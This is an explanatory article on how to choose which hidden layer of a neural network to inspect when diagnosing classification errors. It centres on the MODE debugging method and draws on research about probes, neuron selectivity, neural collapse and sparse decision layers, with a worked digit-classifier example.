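# Choosing which hidden layer to inspect when diagnosing a neural network's errors

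## Layers, features and kinds of error

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a chain of simple numerical steps, and it learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. A classifier is a network that outputs one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9. When the label is wrong, an engineer can learn little about the cause from the label alone. The network computes the label through several intermediate stages, called hidden layers, and the cause may be easier to find at one layer than at another, so an engineer who wants to diagnose the error from inside the network has to choose which layer to inspect.

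*MODE* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2018) made choosing a layer an explicit step of debugging. The idea comes from ordinary software debugging, where a developer compares the internal state of a failing run with that of a passing one. The tool, also called MODE, picks one hidden layer, looks there for features associated with the error, and then selects new training images to correct it.

One invented example is a digit classifier that takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, as input. It has five hidden layers of 64 neurons each, h1 to h5, followed by an output layer of ten neurons, one per digit. Layer h1 is closest to the input, and h5 is the penultimate layer. The network works fairly well, but it often misreads other digits as 5.

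A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. With the most common choice of function, which replaces negative sums by zero, the result is

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The activation depends on the image, but the weights w and the constant b are fixed after training. For a single image, the 64 activations of h3 form a vector, or a point in 64-dimensional space.

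A feature is a property of the input that a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron in h1 has positive weights on one short row of pixels and negative weights on the row beneath. It responds strongly where a bright stroke meets the dark background below it, so its feature is an edge. Edges are primitive features found in nearly every digit. A neuron in h4 can combine many such signals and respond to a closed loop in the lower half of the image, an abstract feature that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. Ma and colleagues treat each neuron as one feature but concede that engineers usually find it very hard to say what a given neuron represents. A feature can also correspond to a direction in the activation space. For example, ten neurons may jointly respond to loops even though none of them does so alone.

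### What inspecting a layer involves

To inspect h3, an engineer runs images through the trained network without changing it, records the 64 activations for each image, sorts the records by whether the network's answer was right, and compares the groups. The simplest comparison takes each neuron i in turn:

difference(i) = mean activation of i on wrong cases − mean activation of i on correct cases

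The result depends on which correct cases go into the second term. Suppose neuron 12 of h3 responds to a lower curve with a gap on its left side, as in a 5. Its mean activation is 2.1 on 5s that the network classifies correctly, 2.0 on 6s that it classifies as 5s, and 0.4 on 6s that it classifies correctly. Against the correct 5s, the difference is −0.1 and neuron 12 looks irrelevant. Against the correct 6s, the difference is +1.6 and neuron 12 looks relevant to the error. Both comparisons are legitimate, since the first shows how the misclassified 6s differ from real 5s and the second shows how they differ from correctly classified 6s. Either difference is only a correlation, so neuron 12 may help cause the error or may just be active when it occurs.

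Comparing neurons one at a time also misses features that spread over many of them. A probe gets round this. It is a small classifier that an engineer trains on one layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. In the usual linear form, each digit d gets a score, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the highest score wins:

score(d) = v_d · h3(x) + c_d

A probe on h3 has 650 numbers to train, 65 for each digit. If it then recognises 90% of the test images, h3 holds enough information to reach that accuracy using only weighted sums. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique. In its experiments, the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear probe at each successive layer, which the paper attributes to an indirect effect of training the last layer to separate them. MODE uses the same technique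 under the name "feature model". It copies the network up to some layer, freezes that part, adds a new output layer and trains only the new connections, which takes between seconds and a few minutes.

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not whether the rest of the network uses it, and this difference often matters for diagnosis. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the layer 12 activations of Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from 2024, to predict whether a statement is true. After some preprocessing, the classifier was right on 94% of a test set of unambiguous truths and lies. The paper concludes that a wrong answer from such a model does not always come from an inability to tell true from false, because later layers can still produce an incorrect output. In the digit classifier, if a probe on h3 correctly classifies the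 6s that the full network labels as 5s, the later layers are failing to use the information in h3. If the probe also gets them wrong, h3 may lack the information or may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

### Two meanings of a faulty layer

A "faulty layer" can mean one that someone configured wrongly in the program, for instance by giving h4 an unsuitable activation function or too few neurons. It can also refer to a network whose program is sound but whose training data led it to learn features that make it confuse 6 with 5. Ma and colleagues call the first kind structural bugs and the second training bugs. They take the network's structure as given and work only on training bugs. Choosing a layer to inspect belongs to this second kind of problem. Calling h3 "faulty" is then imprecise, because its code needs no correction and h3 is only where the reason for the error shows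 most clearly.

A separate line of research develops tools for finding program faults. *DeepLocalize*, by Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), records the values that pass between layers during training and reports the layer and phase in which they become abnormal. On 40 buggy programs, it detected 34 faults and located 21. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, by Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, presents deepmufl, which makes altered copies of a finished model, for example by halving weights or swapping a layer's activation function. It then ranks the layers by how the alterations change results on passing and failing test cases. It ranked the faulty layer first for 53 of 109 bugs, but the paper states that it cannot detect bugs that come from the training data. DEFault, presented by Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural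 Networks*, also leaves out training-data faults. It detected about 94% of 52 real faulty programs and diagnosed about 63%, though only seven of the 52 had layer faults. *DeepFD* (2022) looks for root causes in programs "instead of neurons". These tools performed poorly in later tests. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), found a best average recall of 0.31 among the existing tools, or 0.61 when alternative fixes were also accepted, while the language model GPT-4 reached 0.91. In *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, Jahan (2026) tested DEFault and DeepFD on programs absent from their training data, and their accuracy fell from above 0.65 to 0.32, where guessing gives 0.25. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) describe the newest version, built for the architecture behind language models, in *Hierarchical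 Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*. It also reports the faulty component, but that component is still part of the program.

### Under-fitting and over-fitting bugs

Under MODE's definition, a model has a bug on a label if its test accuracy on that label is lower than the same network structure could reach with training data that perfectly matched the real world. Nobody can compute that ideal accuracy, so Ma and colleagues count any improvement in the test score as a meaningful fix. This makes the definition very broad, because almost any network that someone improves then counts as having had a bug. The tests they use in practice are more concrete.

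Let S(g, p) be the set of images whose true label is g and to which the network gives the label p. The training accuracy for label g is then

TrAcc(g) = |S(g, g)| / Σₚ |S(g, p)|, over the training set

The numerator counts the images of g that the network gets right, and the denominator counts all images of g. The test accuracy TeAcc(g) is the same fraction over the test set, whose images play no part in training. Two thresholds, θ and γ, define the two kinds of bug:

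under-fitting: TrAcc(g) ≤ θ and TeAcc(g) ≤ θ

over-fitting: TrAcc(g) − TeAcc(g) > γ

With an under-fitting bug, the network does badly on a digit even in its training images. Ma and colleagues attribute this to features that don't distinguish the digit or are too weakly connected to its label. With an over-fitting bug, the network does much better on its training images than on new ones. In their example, a network had learned the 7 in one handwriting style, with a bar across the stem, and so recognized 7s in general poorly. Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, can cause the same gap in performance.

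The engineer has to choose both thresholds. For θ, Ma and colleagues suggest looking at what similar models achieve, and mention 90% for image tasks such as face recognition and 60% for language tasks, based on the systems of 2018. They give no value for γ, which applies to a single label. DEFault has a similar threshold for the whole model. Jahan explains that it raises a flag whenever training accuracy and validation accuracy, measured on data held back during training, differ by 0.1 or more at the end of a pass through the training data. Jahan also cautions that the normal gap varies between architectures, so a fixed cut-off still needs testing across them.

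With θ at 90% and γ at 10 percentage points, three digits of the invented classifier come out as follows.

| Digit | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 81% | 78% | 3 points | under-fitting |
| 7 | 99% | 84% | 15 points | over-fitting |
| 3 | 91% | 83% | 8 points | neither |

Digits 6 and 7 are clear cases, but digit 3's label depends on the thresholds. It has an under-fitting bug if θ is raised to 92%, an over-fitting bug if γ is lowered to 5 points instead, and both if both changes are made, since the definitions allow the categories to overlap. The label matters in practice because MODE searches the layers from the input side for under-fitting bugs and from the output side for over-fitting ones. A small change in a threshold can therefore change which layer the engineer inspects, even though the network is the same.

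In their main experiments, Ma and colleagues did not use the thresholds. For each network, they took the label with the lowest training and test accuracy as the under-fitting bug, and the label with good training accuracy but the lowest test accuracy as the over-fitting bug. For other networks with no obviously weak label, they started from the label with the largest difference between training and validation accuracy. These methods only rank labels within a network, so the weakest label in a very good network may not be a bug.

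### Wrong 5s and missed 5s

The classifier's main complaint, that it reads other digits as 5, does not appear in the table, and the definitions would not put it there. Give the network a test set of 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. It labels 96 of the 5s correctly and misses four; these four are the false negatives for the label 5. It also gives the label 5 to sixteen 6s, eleven 3s, nine 8s and four 9s. These 40 images are the false positives. The two standard measures for a label treat them differently:

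recall(5) = 96 / (96 + 4) = 96%

precision(5) = 96 / (96 + 40) ≈ 71%

MODE's per-label accuracy is recall. For the label 5, its denominator includes only images that really are 5s, whatever the network answered. If the training accuracy for 5 is 98%, the label passes both tests easily, although nearly three in ten of the images the network calls 5 are other digits. MODE counts those errors against the images' true digits. Sixteen of the 22 mistakes on 6 and eleven of the 17 on 3 are false 5s, so an engineer who relies on per-label accuracy may investigate 6 and 3 separately even though most of the mistakes on both digits have a single cause.

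Ma and colleagues run into this problem. They describe a model that misreads 6 as 5, and report its accuracy on digit 5 as 74%, against 88% overall. By their formula, the 74% reflects 5s that the model took for something else, while a 6 that it took for a 5 lowers the figure for 6. When they compare wrong and correct cases, they do separate images wrongly assigned to a label from images of that label assigned elsewhere. But part of their remedy for an under-fitting bug works on the first group, and the test for such a bug counts only the second. The mismatch does little harm if a network confuses two digits equally in both directions, but in the invented classifier the first group has 40 cases and the second has four.

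Averages over only four missed 5s, taken for each of 64 neurons, will be mostly noise. The forty false 5s give steadier averages, but they come from four different digits. MODE pools everything that the network wrongly assigns to a label, which can blur separate causes together. For example, the network might misread the 6s because of a gap in the loop and the 9s because of a flat top stroke. Splitting the false 5s by true digit keeps such causes apart but leaves smaller groups of sixteen, eleven, nine and four.

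## Why the first and last layers can hide a fault

Ma and colleagues give different reasons for avoiding layers close to the input and layers close to the output. Features near the input may contribute to many labels, so retraining them may have no effect specific to the faulty label. Features near the output may each take up part of the faulty behaviour of earlier layers. Each then adds only a little to the misclassification, which makes the faulty features hard to identify. Ma and colleagues present both reasons as possibilities and conclude only that a layer too near either end "may lead to sub-optimal results".

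Generality makes repair difficult, because an engineer could find the right edge feature in h1 and still be unable to change it without disturbing other digits. Diffuseness makes it hard to tell which features to change, which is a problem for diagnosis. The case for inspecting a middle layer depends mostly on diffuseness. If generality were the only problem, h5 would be the best layer to inspect, because its features serve the fewest labels.

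### Features that serve many labels

Suppose retraining raises all of one neuron's incoming weights and its constant by 10%, so that its activation also rises by 10%. An edge neuron in h1 with a mean activation of 1.2 on 5s and 1.0 on the other digits shifts by 0.12 on 5s and 0.10 on the others. A loop neuron in h4 with a mean activation of 1.8 on 6s and 0.4 on the other digits shifts by 0.18 on 6s and 0.04 on the others. The change in the edge neuron is hardly specific to any digit, though later layers can partly compensate for it.

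Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, put a number on this property, which they call class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's mean activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. A neuron with the same mean on every class scores 0, and one active for only a single class scores 1. The edge neuron scores 0.09 and the loop neuron 0.64. Morcos and colleagues found that selectivity rose with depth in an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (a much larger collection with 1,000 classes). *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) reports the same pattern in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012,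 whose first four layers were much less selective than its higher ones.

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested how general a network's features are by reusing its layers for a different task. They split the ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them and trained new upper layers on B. If the hybrid classifies B as well as the original B network does, the copied features are general, at least with respect to B. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from the B network.

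The original networks reached 62.5% accuracy. Transferring layers 1 and 2 caused almost no loss, layer 3 caused a small loss, and layers 4 to 7 caused clearly more. The control also lost accuracy when the cut fell at layers 3 to 6, with the largest losses at 4 and 5. Yosinski and colleagues explain that neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and new upper layers could not relearn this adaptation. At layers 6 and 7 the control was back near its original accuracy, so most of the remaining loss there came from features specialised to task A. In a second experiment, where A held only man-made objects and B only natural ones, accuracy at the last transferred layer fell by 25%, compared with 8% when A and B were random halves.

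This supports the idea that early features are general across tasks, but the generality argument concerns labels within one task. A detector for green texture might transfer perfectly from A to B and still help mainly with recognizing plants in each. The control result also complicates the choice of a middle layer, since a feature found at layer 4 or 5 of this network may only make sense together with the layer above it. The loss in the control disappeared when all layers were free to learn, so it won't necessarily hinder a repair that retrains the whole network, as MODE's does.

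Ablation gives more direct evidence about what a neuron does. The experimenter fixes one neuron's activation at zero and measures how much the network's performance drops. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, including a small digit classifier, ablations in early layers did more damage than ablations in later ones. This fits the generality argument, but the overall drop doesn't show how the damage is divided among labels. Removing a neuron may ruin recognition of a single digit yet lower overall performance by the same amount as removing another that slightly harms recognition of all ten.

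Results for individual classes are more mixed. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier work in which removing one neuron barely changed overall accuracy but could greatly change the accuracy of single classes. Some of the neurons carried general features and others class-specific ones. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between a neuron's selectivity and the largest accuracy drop that removing it caused in any class. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

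Although early features are widely shared, a label's fault does not necessarily lie in a selective late neuron. In the digit classifier, Morcos and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was negative (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Deleting some selective units in AlexNet improved its performance.

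As *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out, ablating a single neuron changes little if other neurons carry the same information, even when the network depends heavily on that information. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalizing selectivity during training. Their networks did not need selective neurons to work well, and in some cases learning them made performance worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that such neurons appear in the first passes through the training data, and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. An engineer debugging a finished network could therefore find a very selective neuron that no longer matters much.

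The generality argument may also have an exception, since a primitive feature can mark a single class. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels in three classes. Each image contained a simple cue, which was whether the scattered pixels were spread evenly or gathered in the centre or corners, and an abstract cue, which was a particular combination of three plus signs and crosses. Either cue was enough to classify the image. A network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained on both cues, scored 96.17% on images that had only the pixel pattern and 33.26%, no better than guessing, on images that had only the symbols. Networks with up to ten hidden layers behaved similarly. When 23% of the images had a misleading pattern, accuracy on the symbols alone rose to 85.01%.

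Wolnitza and Dellen did not check which layer carried the pattern, but their result suggests how a fault could be both low-level and specific to one label. If nearly all the training images of 7 came from a scanner that left a bright corner, a neuron in h1 that responds to that corner would contribute mainly to the label 7. An engineer who skipped h1 on principle might miss the fault.

### Faults spread over many neurons

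You can compare a middle layer with a late one by taking ten neurons in each that are associated with the false 5s. A neuron's differential importance is its importance for the wrong cases minus its importance for the correct ones.

| Layer | Differential importance | Total | Share of the top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle | 0.60 for one neuron, 0.05 for each of nine | 1.05 | 57% |
| late | 0.105 for each of ten | 1.05 | 10% |

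In the middle layer, one neuron accounts for more than half of the total, while in the late layer it takes five neurons to reach half. The late layer's ranking is also fragile, because an error of 0.02 in each score would make the order of its ten neurons arbitrary. The same error would leave the middle layer's top neuron in first place.

Ma and colleagues offer this picture as an intuition when explaining their design. They didn't measure how widely importance is spread at different depths. They also tested different target layers, but that test measures the overall effect of choosing a layer, so it can't show that diffuseness explains the result.

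In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) provide evidence that bears on part of the claim. They treat a network as a feature extractor followed by one linear decision layer, and measure how much accuracy depends on the features with the largest weights. Their ImageNet classifier has 2,048 features in its penultimate layer and an accuracy of 74.03%. Accuracy fell to 58.46% with only the ten most heavily weighted features for each class, and to 55.22% with only the other features. The two results differed more in a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Its top five features gave 53.10%, little better than chance, while the rest gave 91.28%, almost the same as the full model.

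A ten-class scene classifier behaved differently. Its top ten features gave 83.60%, the rest gave 81.20%, and all together gave 83.30%. Either group was enough by itself, so the late layer held several copies of the evidence, and an engineer could learn a lot from the top features. The invented digit classifier also has ten classes and might resemble this case. But Wong and colleagues measured the evidence for classes, and a fault may spread differently. They also didn't compare the late layer with a middle layer, so their figures can't show that evidence is more concentrated there.

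### Neural collapse

Late layers might also hide a fault by removing differences between images of the same class. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of a classifier, typically once it makes almost no errors on its training data. As *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) defines its first component, the variance of the penultimate layer's activations within a class vanishes as training proceeds. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), measures this with two quantities. For K classes with n training images each, let f(k,i) be the activation vector of image i in class k, μ_k the mean vector of that class, and μ_G the mean of all the class means. Then

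within-class spread: Σ_W = (1/Kn) Σₖ Σᵢ (f(k,i) − μ_k)(f(k,i) − μ_k)ᵀ

between-class spread: Σ_B = (1/K) Σₖ (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ

Collapse means that Σ_W shrinks towards zero while the class means stay apart. The means also spread out evenly, so with ten digits the angle between any two means, measured from their common centre, approaches about 96 degrees. The output layer's weights line up with the means, and the network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

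If this process were complete and also covered misread images, h5 would be useless for finding causes, because it would hold only the network's answer. Every 6 that the network reads as a 5 would lie at the mean of the 5s. Comparing it with correctly read 5s would show no difference, and comparing it with correctly read 6s would always give μ₅ − μ₆, whether the cause was a gap in the loop or an unusually short upper stroke.

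Real errors fit this description less neatly. Collapse concerns training images after the training error has come close to zero, so the argument applies poorly to under-fitting bugs such as digit 6 in the invented classifier, which has a training accuracy of only 81%. Digit 7, with a training accuracy of 99%, is a better candidate, but most of its errors occur on test images. The definition does not determine where test images fall, and some may well lie between the means. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) also notes that practical networks typically don't reach exact collapse. One reason is that deep layers can't arbitrarily rearrange intermediate features that are far from collapsed, so some of the earlier differences can remain.

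Parker and Onal (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some degree of collapse in most hidden layers across a variety of architectures and datasets, usually more in deeper layers. Yet almost all of the reduction in within-class variance took place in the shallower layers. After that, the main change was growing angles between class means. This is a problem for choosing a middle layer, since much of the variation that might reveal a cause could already be gone by h3. Parker and Onal also found that simple datasets need only the shallower layers, so the problem may be worse for digits than for photographs.

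A collapsed layer can still be useful for other purposes. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses the output layer's weights as a stand-in for the class means and tracks how the angles between them vary to decide which test cases to run first. Monitors that watch late layers for wrong predictions also need only detect an error, not explain it. But lost variation seems to matter when a network is applied to new tasks. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) cites several studies in which networks with more diverse last-layer features transferred better, which is consistent with Yosinski and colleagues' finding that late features are specialised.

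### Separating classes and separating causes

A layer can separate the digits very well but the causes of error very badly. Suppose the 6s misread as 5s fall into two equal groups, one with a gap in the loop and one with a short upper stroke. The next table gives invented distances between group means, measured in within-group standard deviations. If the two groups in each pair are equally common and normally distributed, a cut halfway between their means classifies a share Φ(distance / 2) correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

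| Layer | Distance between 5s and 6s | Accuracy on 5 versus 6 | Distance between the two causes | Accuracy on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 3.0 | 93% | 2.8 | 92% |
| h5 | 9.0 | over 99.9% | 0.3 | 56% |

A probe trained to recognise digits would do best on h5, but an engineer who wants to know why a 6 became a 5 would learn much more from h3. The probe in MODE learns from digit labels, so its accuracy measures only how well a layer separates the digits. To measure how well the layer separates errors by cause, the engineer would have to sort some errors by suspected cause and train a second probe to tell the groups apart. The sixteen misread 6s in the invented test set would be far too few for that.

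*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) shows a similar conflict in a comparison of layers. Its system trains a classifier together with a small second network, the interpreter, which takes chosen hidden layers as input. The interpreter converts them into a short list of learned features, called attributes, and predicts the class from a weighted sum of the attributes. The aim is to explain each prediction by a few attributes that a person can recognise, such as the ears of a dog. One test used an 18-layer network and 100,000 sketches of ten kinds of animal and fruit. When the interpreter used the last convolutional block, only one attribute was active for each image, and each attribute belonged to a single class. An attribute that is active for all cats and nothing else only repeats the label, so Parekh and colleagues used the two blocks before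 the last one instead.

They then compared three single layers. Fidelity is the share of images on which the interpreter and the classifier agree, and a lower reconstruction loss means the attributes preserve more of the original image.

| Layer read | Fidelity | Reconstruction loss | Mean number of important attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th convolutional | 78.0% | 0.074 | 1.873 |
| 13th convolutional | 85.6% | 0.073 | 1.905 |
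| 16th convolutional | 96.0% | 0.081 | 1.562 |

Using the latest layer reproduced the classifier's decisions far better than using any other layer, but reconstructed the input slightly worse. Parekh and colleagues still recommend starting near the output and moving back if the attributes become trivial. In MODE, Ma and colleagues worry that no late feature dominates, but here the late block failed with a single attribute that dominated completely and explained nothing. This may come partly from the training procedure, which rewards the interpreter for using few attributes. Parekh and colleagues say that other settings might also have solved the problem, and they did not test whether any layer separated the causes of errors.

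### Faults that lie along one direction

The main objection to the diffuseness argument is that a fault can spread over many neurons and still be easy to find. In the late layer of the earlier example, the ten equally important neurons define a direction in activation space. If their activations all rise slightly when the network misreads a 6, the sum rises clearly, and a linear probe can learn to use that sum.

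Suppose the fault raises each of ten activations by half a standard deviation, and the activations otherwise vary independently. With equal numbers of faulty and sound cases, the best threshold on a single neuron classifies Φ(0.25), or 60%, of them correctly. The sum of all ten shifts by 10 × 0.5 = 5 and has a standard deviation of √10 ≈ 3.16. That is a shift of 1.58 standard deviations, so the best threshold on the sum classifies Φ(0.79), or 79%, correctly. This gain depends heavily on the neurons being independent. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum rises to about 7.4 and its accuracy falls to 63%, hardly better than one neuron.

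MODE itself already works with a direction when it selects new training images. It arranges the differential importances of a layer in a vector, called the differential heat map, and scores each candidate image by a weighted sum:

score(image) = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ

Here v is the image's activation vector at the target layer and d is the heat map. Ten neurons at 0.105 can influence this score as strongly as one at 0.60 and nine at 0.05. Diffuseness therefore hinders MODE's selection step less than it hinders a person who inspects neurons one by one. The argument is much stronger for methods that examine neurons individually than for those that combine them.

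Some indirect evidence supports the objection. Morcos and colleagues cite several neuroscience studies that decoded information about a task with high accuracy from groups of individually unselective neurons. Those studies looked at tasks, and mostly at brains, so they don't establish that a classifier's errors lie along one direction. Errors with different causes could also lie along different directions, and pooling all the false 5s would mix them.

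Finding a direction also takes data. In a space of 64 dimensions, a linear rule can almost always separate up to 65 points perfectly, however they are labelled. Sixteen misread 6s and sixteen correct ones make only 32 points, so a probe on h5 would find a perfect "fault direction" even if the labels were random. Only its accuracy on cases left out of training is informative, and with so few errors, hardly any can be left out.

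### Making the last layer sparse

Wong and colleagues offer another way round diffuseness, which is to change how the network combines its late features. They keep all the hidden layers and replace only the decision layer, with one that uses as few features as possible. In the simplest version, a linear regression with features X and target y, they choose the weights β that minimise

(1/2N) ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α)/2 · ‖β‖² + α · ‖β‖₁ ]

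The first term is the prediction error over N examples. The second is a penalty on large weights, whose strength depends on λ. The last part of the penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, so a larger λ leaves fewer features. Wong and colleagues chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

For ImageNet, 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features were enough for each class, and accuracy fell only from 74.03% to 72.24%. The top ten features for each class now gave 69.78% accuracy by themselves, up from 58.46%, and the remaining features gave only 10.84%. Both versions use the same penultimate layer, so much of the original spread came from the decision layer's weights, not the features. This matters for MODE because its importance scores are the weights of a newly trained output layer. An engineer could add the same penalty when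 training that layer on h5, which might concentrate the heat map without moving to an earlier layer.

The sparse version also made individual errors easier to explain. In over 30% of its misclassifications, setting a single feature to zero corrected the answer. Wong and colleagues also showed misclassified images to people, with pictures of the features behind the wrong and the right class but without the labels. In about 71% of cases, participants judged that the feature for the wrong class was present in the image, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. About 60% of the time, they thought the wrong class's feature matched the image better than the correct class's feature did. Many of these errors therefore had a visible cause that could still be traced in the last hidden layer.

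The sparse network differs from the one the engineer set out to debug. If two features carry the same information, the penalty may keep one and drop the other, even though the original network uses both. Wong and colleagues tested how well one diagnosis applied to the original network. In a sparse version of a model that flags toxic comments, they found that words for identity groups counted as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic comments made the sparse version call 74.4% of them non-toxic. The original model made the same mistake on 62.2% of these comments, even though inspecting its own decision layer had not made the problem obvious.

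## Finding the layer where accuracy stops rising

MODE chooses its target layer by checking how much accuracy each further layer adds. Ma and colleagues expect accuracy to rise steeply over the first few layers, as the features become more abstract, and then to level off near its peak at what they call the saturation point. After too many layers, accuracy may fall again because the features have become too specific to the training data. MODE picks the layer at the start of the plateau for an under-fitting bug, and the layer at the end, just before accuracy falls, for an over-fitting bug.

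### Algorithm 1

Ma and colleagues print the procedure for under-fitting bugs as Algorithm 1. It needs a trained network, its training set and a test set, and it visits the hidden layers in order from the input towards the output. At each layer l, it goes through these steps:

1. Build the feature model for l by freezing the network up to l and training a new output layer on top of it with the training set.
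2. Run the feature model on the test set and record the result as a distribution.
3. Compute the Bhattacharyya distance between this distribution and the one recorded for the previous layer.
4. If the distance is at or below a threshold α, stop and return the layer before l. Otherwise, keep the new distribution and move on to the next layer.

If the distance never falls to α, the algorithm returns the output layer, which leaves the engineer with no hidden layer to inspect. Layer h1 has no predecessor to compare with, so the algorithm uses an initial value that the paper doesn't define. If h1's result were close to that value, the search would stop at once and return the input.

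Ma and colleagues don't give a value for α either. Later in the paper they reuse the letter, with values of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45, for the share of specially selected images in the retraining data.

### The Bhattacharyya distance

The Bhattacharyya distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions p and q over the same labels, it is

D(p, q) = −ln Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum equals 1 when the distributions are identical, which makes the distance zero. As they overlap less, the sum shrinks and the distance grows.

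Suppose a problem has three labels. The feature model for one layer assigns 70% of the test images to the first label, 20% to the second and 10% to the third, and the feature model for the next layer assigns 60%, 30% and 10%. Then

√(0.7 × 0.6) + √(0.2 × 0.3) + √(0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.648 + 0.245 + 0.100 = 0.993

D ≈ −ln 0.993 ≈ 0.007

The label has changed for at least one image in ten, yet the distance is tiny. The search would stop here with an α of 0.01 but continue with an α of 0.005.

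With ten labels, the distances can be even smaller. Suppose the feature model for h1 labels 160 of 1,000 digit images as 5 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits, while the feature model for h2 assigns exactly 100 images to each digit. The first model has a strong bias towards 5 and the second has none, but the distance between them is only about 0.004. Anyone using Algorithm 1 therefore has to tune α in the range of thousandths, with no published value to start from.

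### Searching forwards and backwards

Ma and colleagues choose the search direction based on what they think is wrong with the network. In an under-fitting bug, the network lacks good features for a label, so they search forward from the input for the layer where further abstraction is about to stop improving accuracy. New training images can enrich the features there. In an over-fitting bug, the features are too specific. The search then starts at the output, where features are most specific, and moves backward to the layer where the network is about to become "over-abstracted", so that new images can suppress the faulty features. This reasoning is an intuition, and they report no experiment that runs both searches on the same bug. They also omit the backward algorithm, saying it is similar to the forward one.

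To illustrate the two searches, suppose an engineer trains a probe on each hidden layer of the invented digit classifier and gets the accuracies below. The search stops when accuracy changes by one percentage point or less between neighbouring layers. This rule replaces the Bhattacharyya distance to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Layer | Probe accuracy | Change from the layer below |
|---|---|---|
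| h1 | 62% | |
| h2 | 81% | +19 points |
| h3 | 90% | +9 points |
| h4 | 90.5% | +0.5 points |
| h5 | 88% | −2.5 points |

The forward search passes h2 and h3 because each raises accuracy a lot. At h4, accuracy changes by only half a point, so the search stops and returns the previous layer, h3.

The backward search starts at h5. Layer h4 differs from it by 2.5 points, so the search continues. Layer h3 differs from h4 by half a point, so the search stops. Assuming the omitted algorithm mirrors the forward one, it returns h4, the layer it visited just before h3. A programmer who reused the instruction "return the layer before l" unchanged would get h2, on the steep part of the curve.

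Under these rules, an engineer would inspect h3 to diagnose the under-fitting on digit 6 and h4 to diagnose the over-fitting on digit 7. These layers are adjacent only because accuracy stays level for just two layers. In a network where it stayed level for twenty, they could be nineteen layers apart.

### The test on four digit networks

Ma and colleagues tested their layer choice on two under-fitting and two over-fitting bugs in four five-layer digit classifiers. They generated MODE's heat maps of neuron importance from different layers and compared the test accuracy after repair with each. The layer their search had picked gave the highest accuracy every time. They report the same result for a few other applications and models but leave out the details.

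The result is unlikely to be luck. The paper's introductory example counts the input and output layers, so a "4 layer" network has two hidden layers. By that count, the tested networks have three hidden layers each, and a random choice would find the best one in all four networks about once in 81 attempts. But if the best layer was in the same position in all four, a fixed rule such as "always take the second hidden layer" could have done equally well without any search. The networks were also much alike, since three have about 185,000 parameters and the fourth has 122,000.

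Ma and colleagues credit Algorithm 1 with all four choices, but the printed version handles only under-fitting, so it accounts for only two of the successes. The other two came from the backward search, which nobody can check against a description. With three hidden layers, a search has few chances to stop in the wrong place. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about how the method would work on a network with 50 or 150 layers, where the accuracy curve may have several level stretches or none.

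### Gaps in the stopping rule

The paper is inconsistent about which layer MODE returns. In one passage, MODE chooses the first layer whose accuracy differs little from that of the previously analysed layer, which is h4 in the example. In the pseudocode and another passage that explains it, MODE returns the layer before that, h3. An engineer who inspects h4 looks at different neurons from one who inspects h3, so the two may select different training images.

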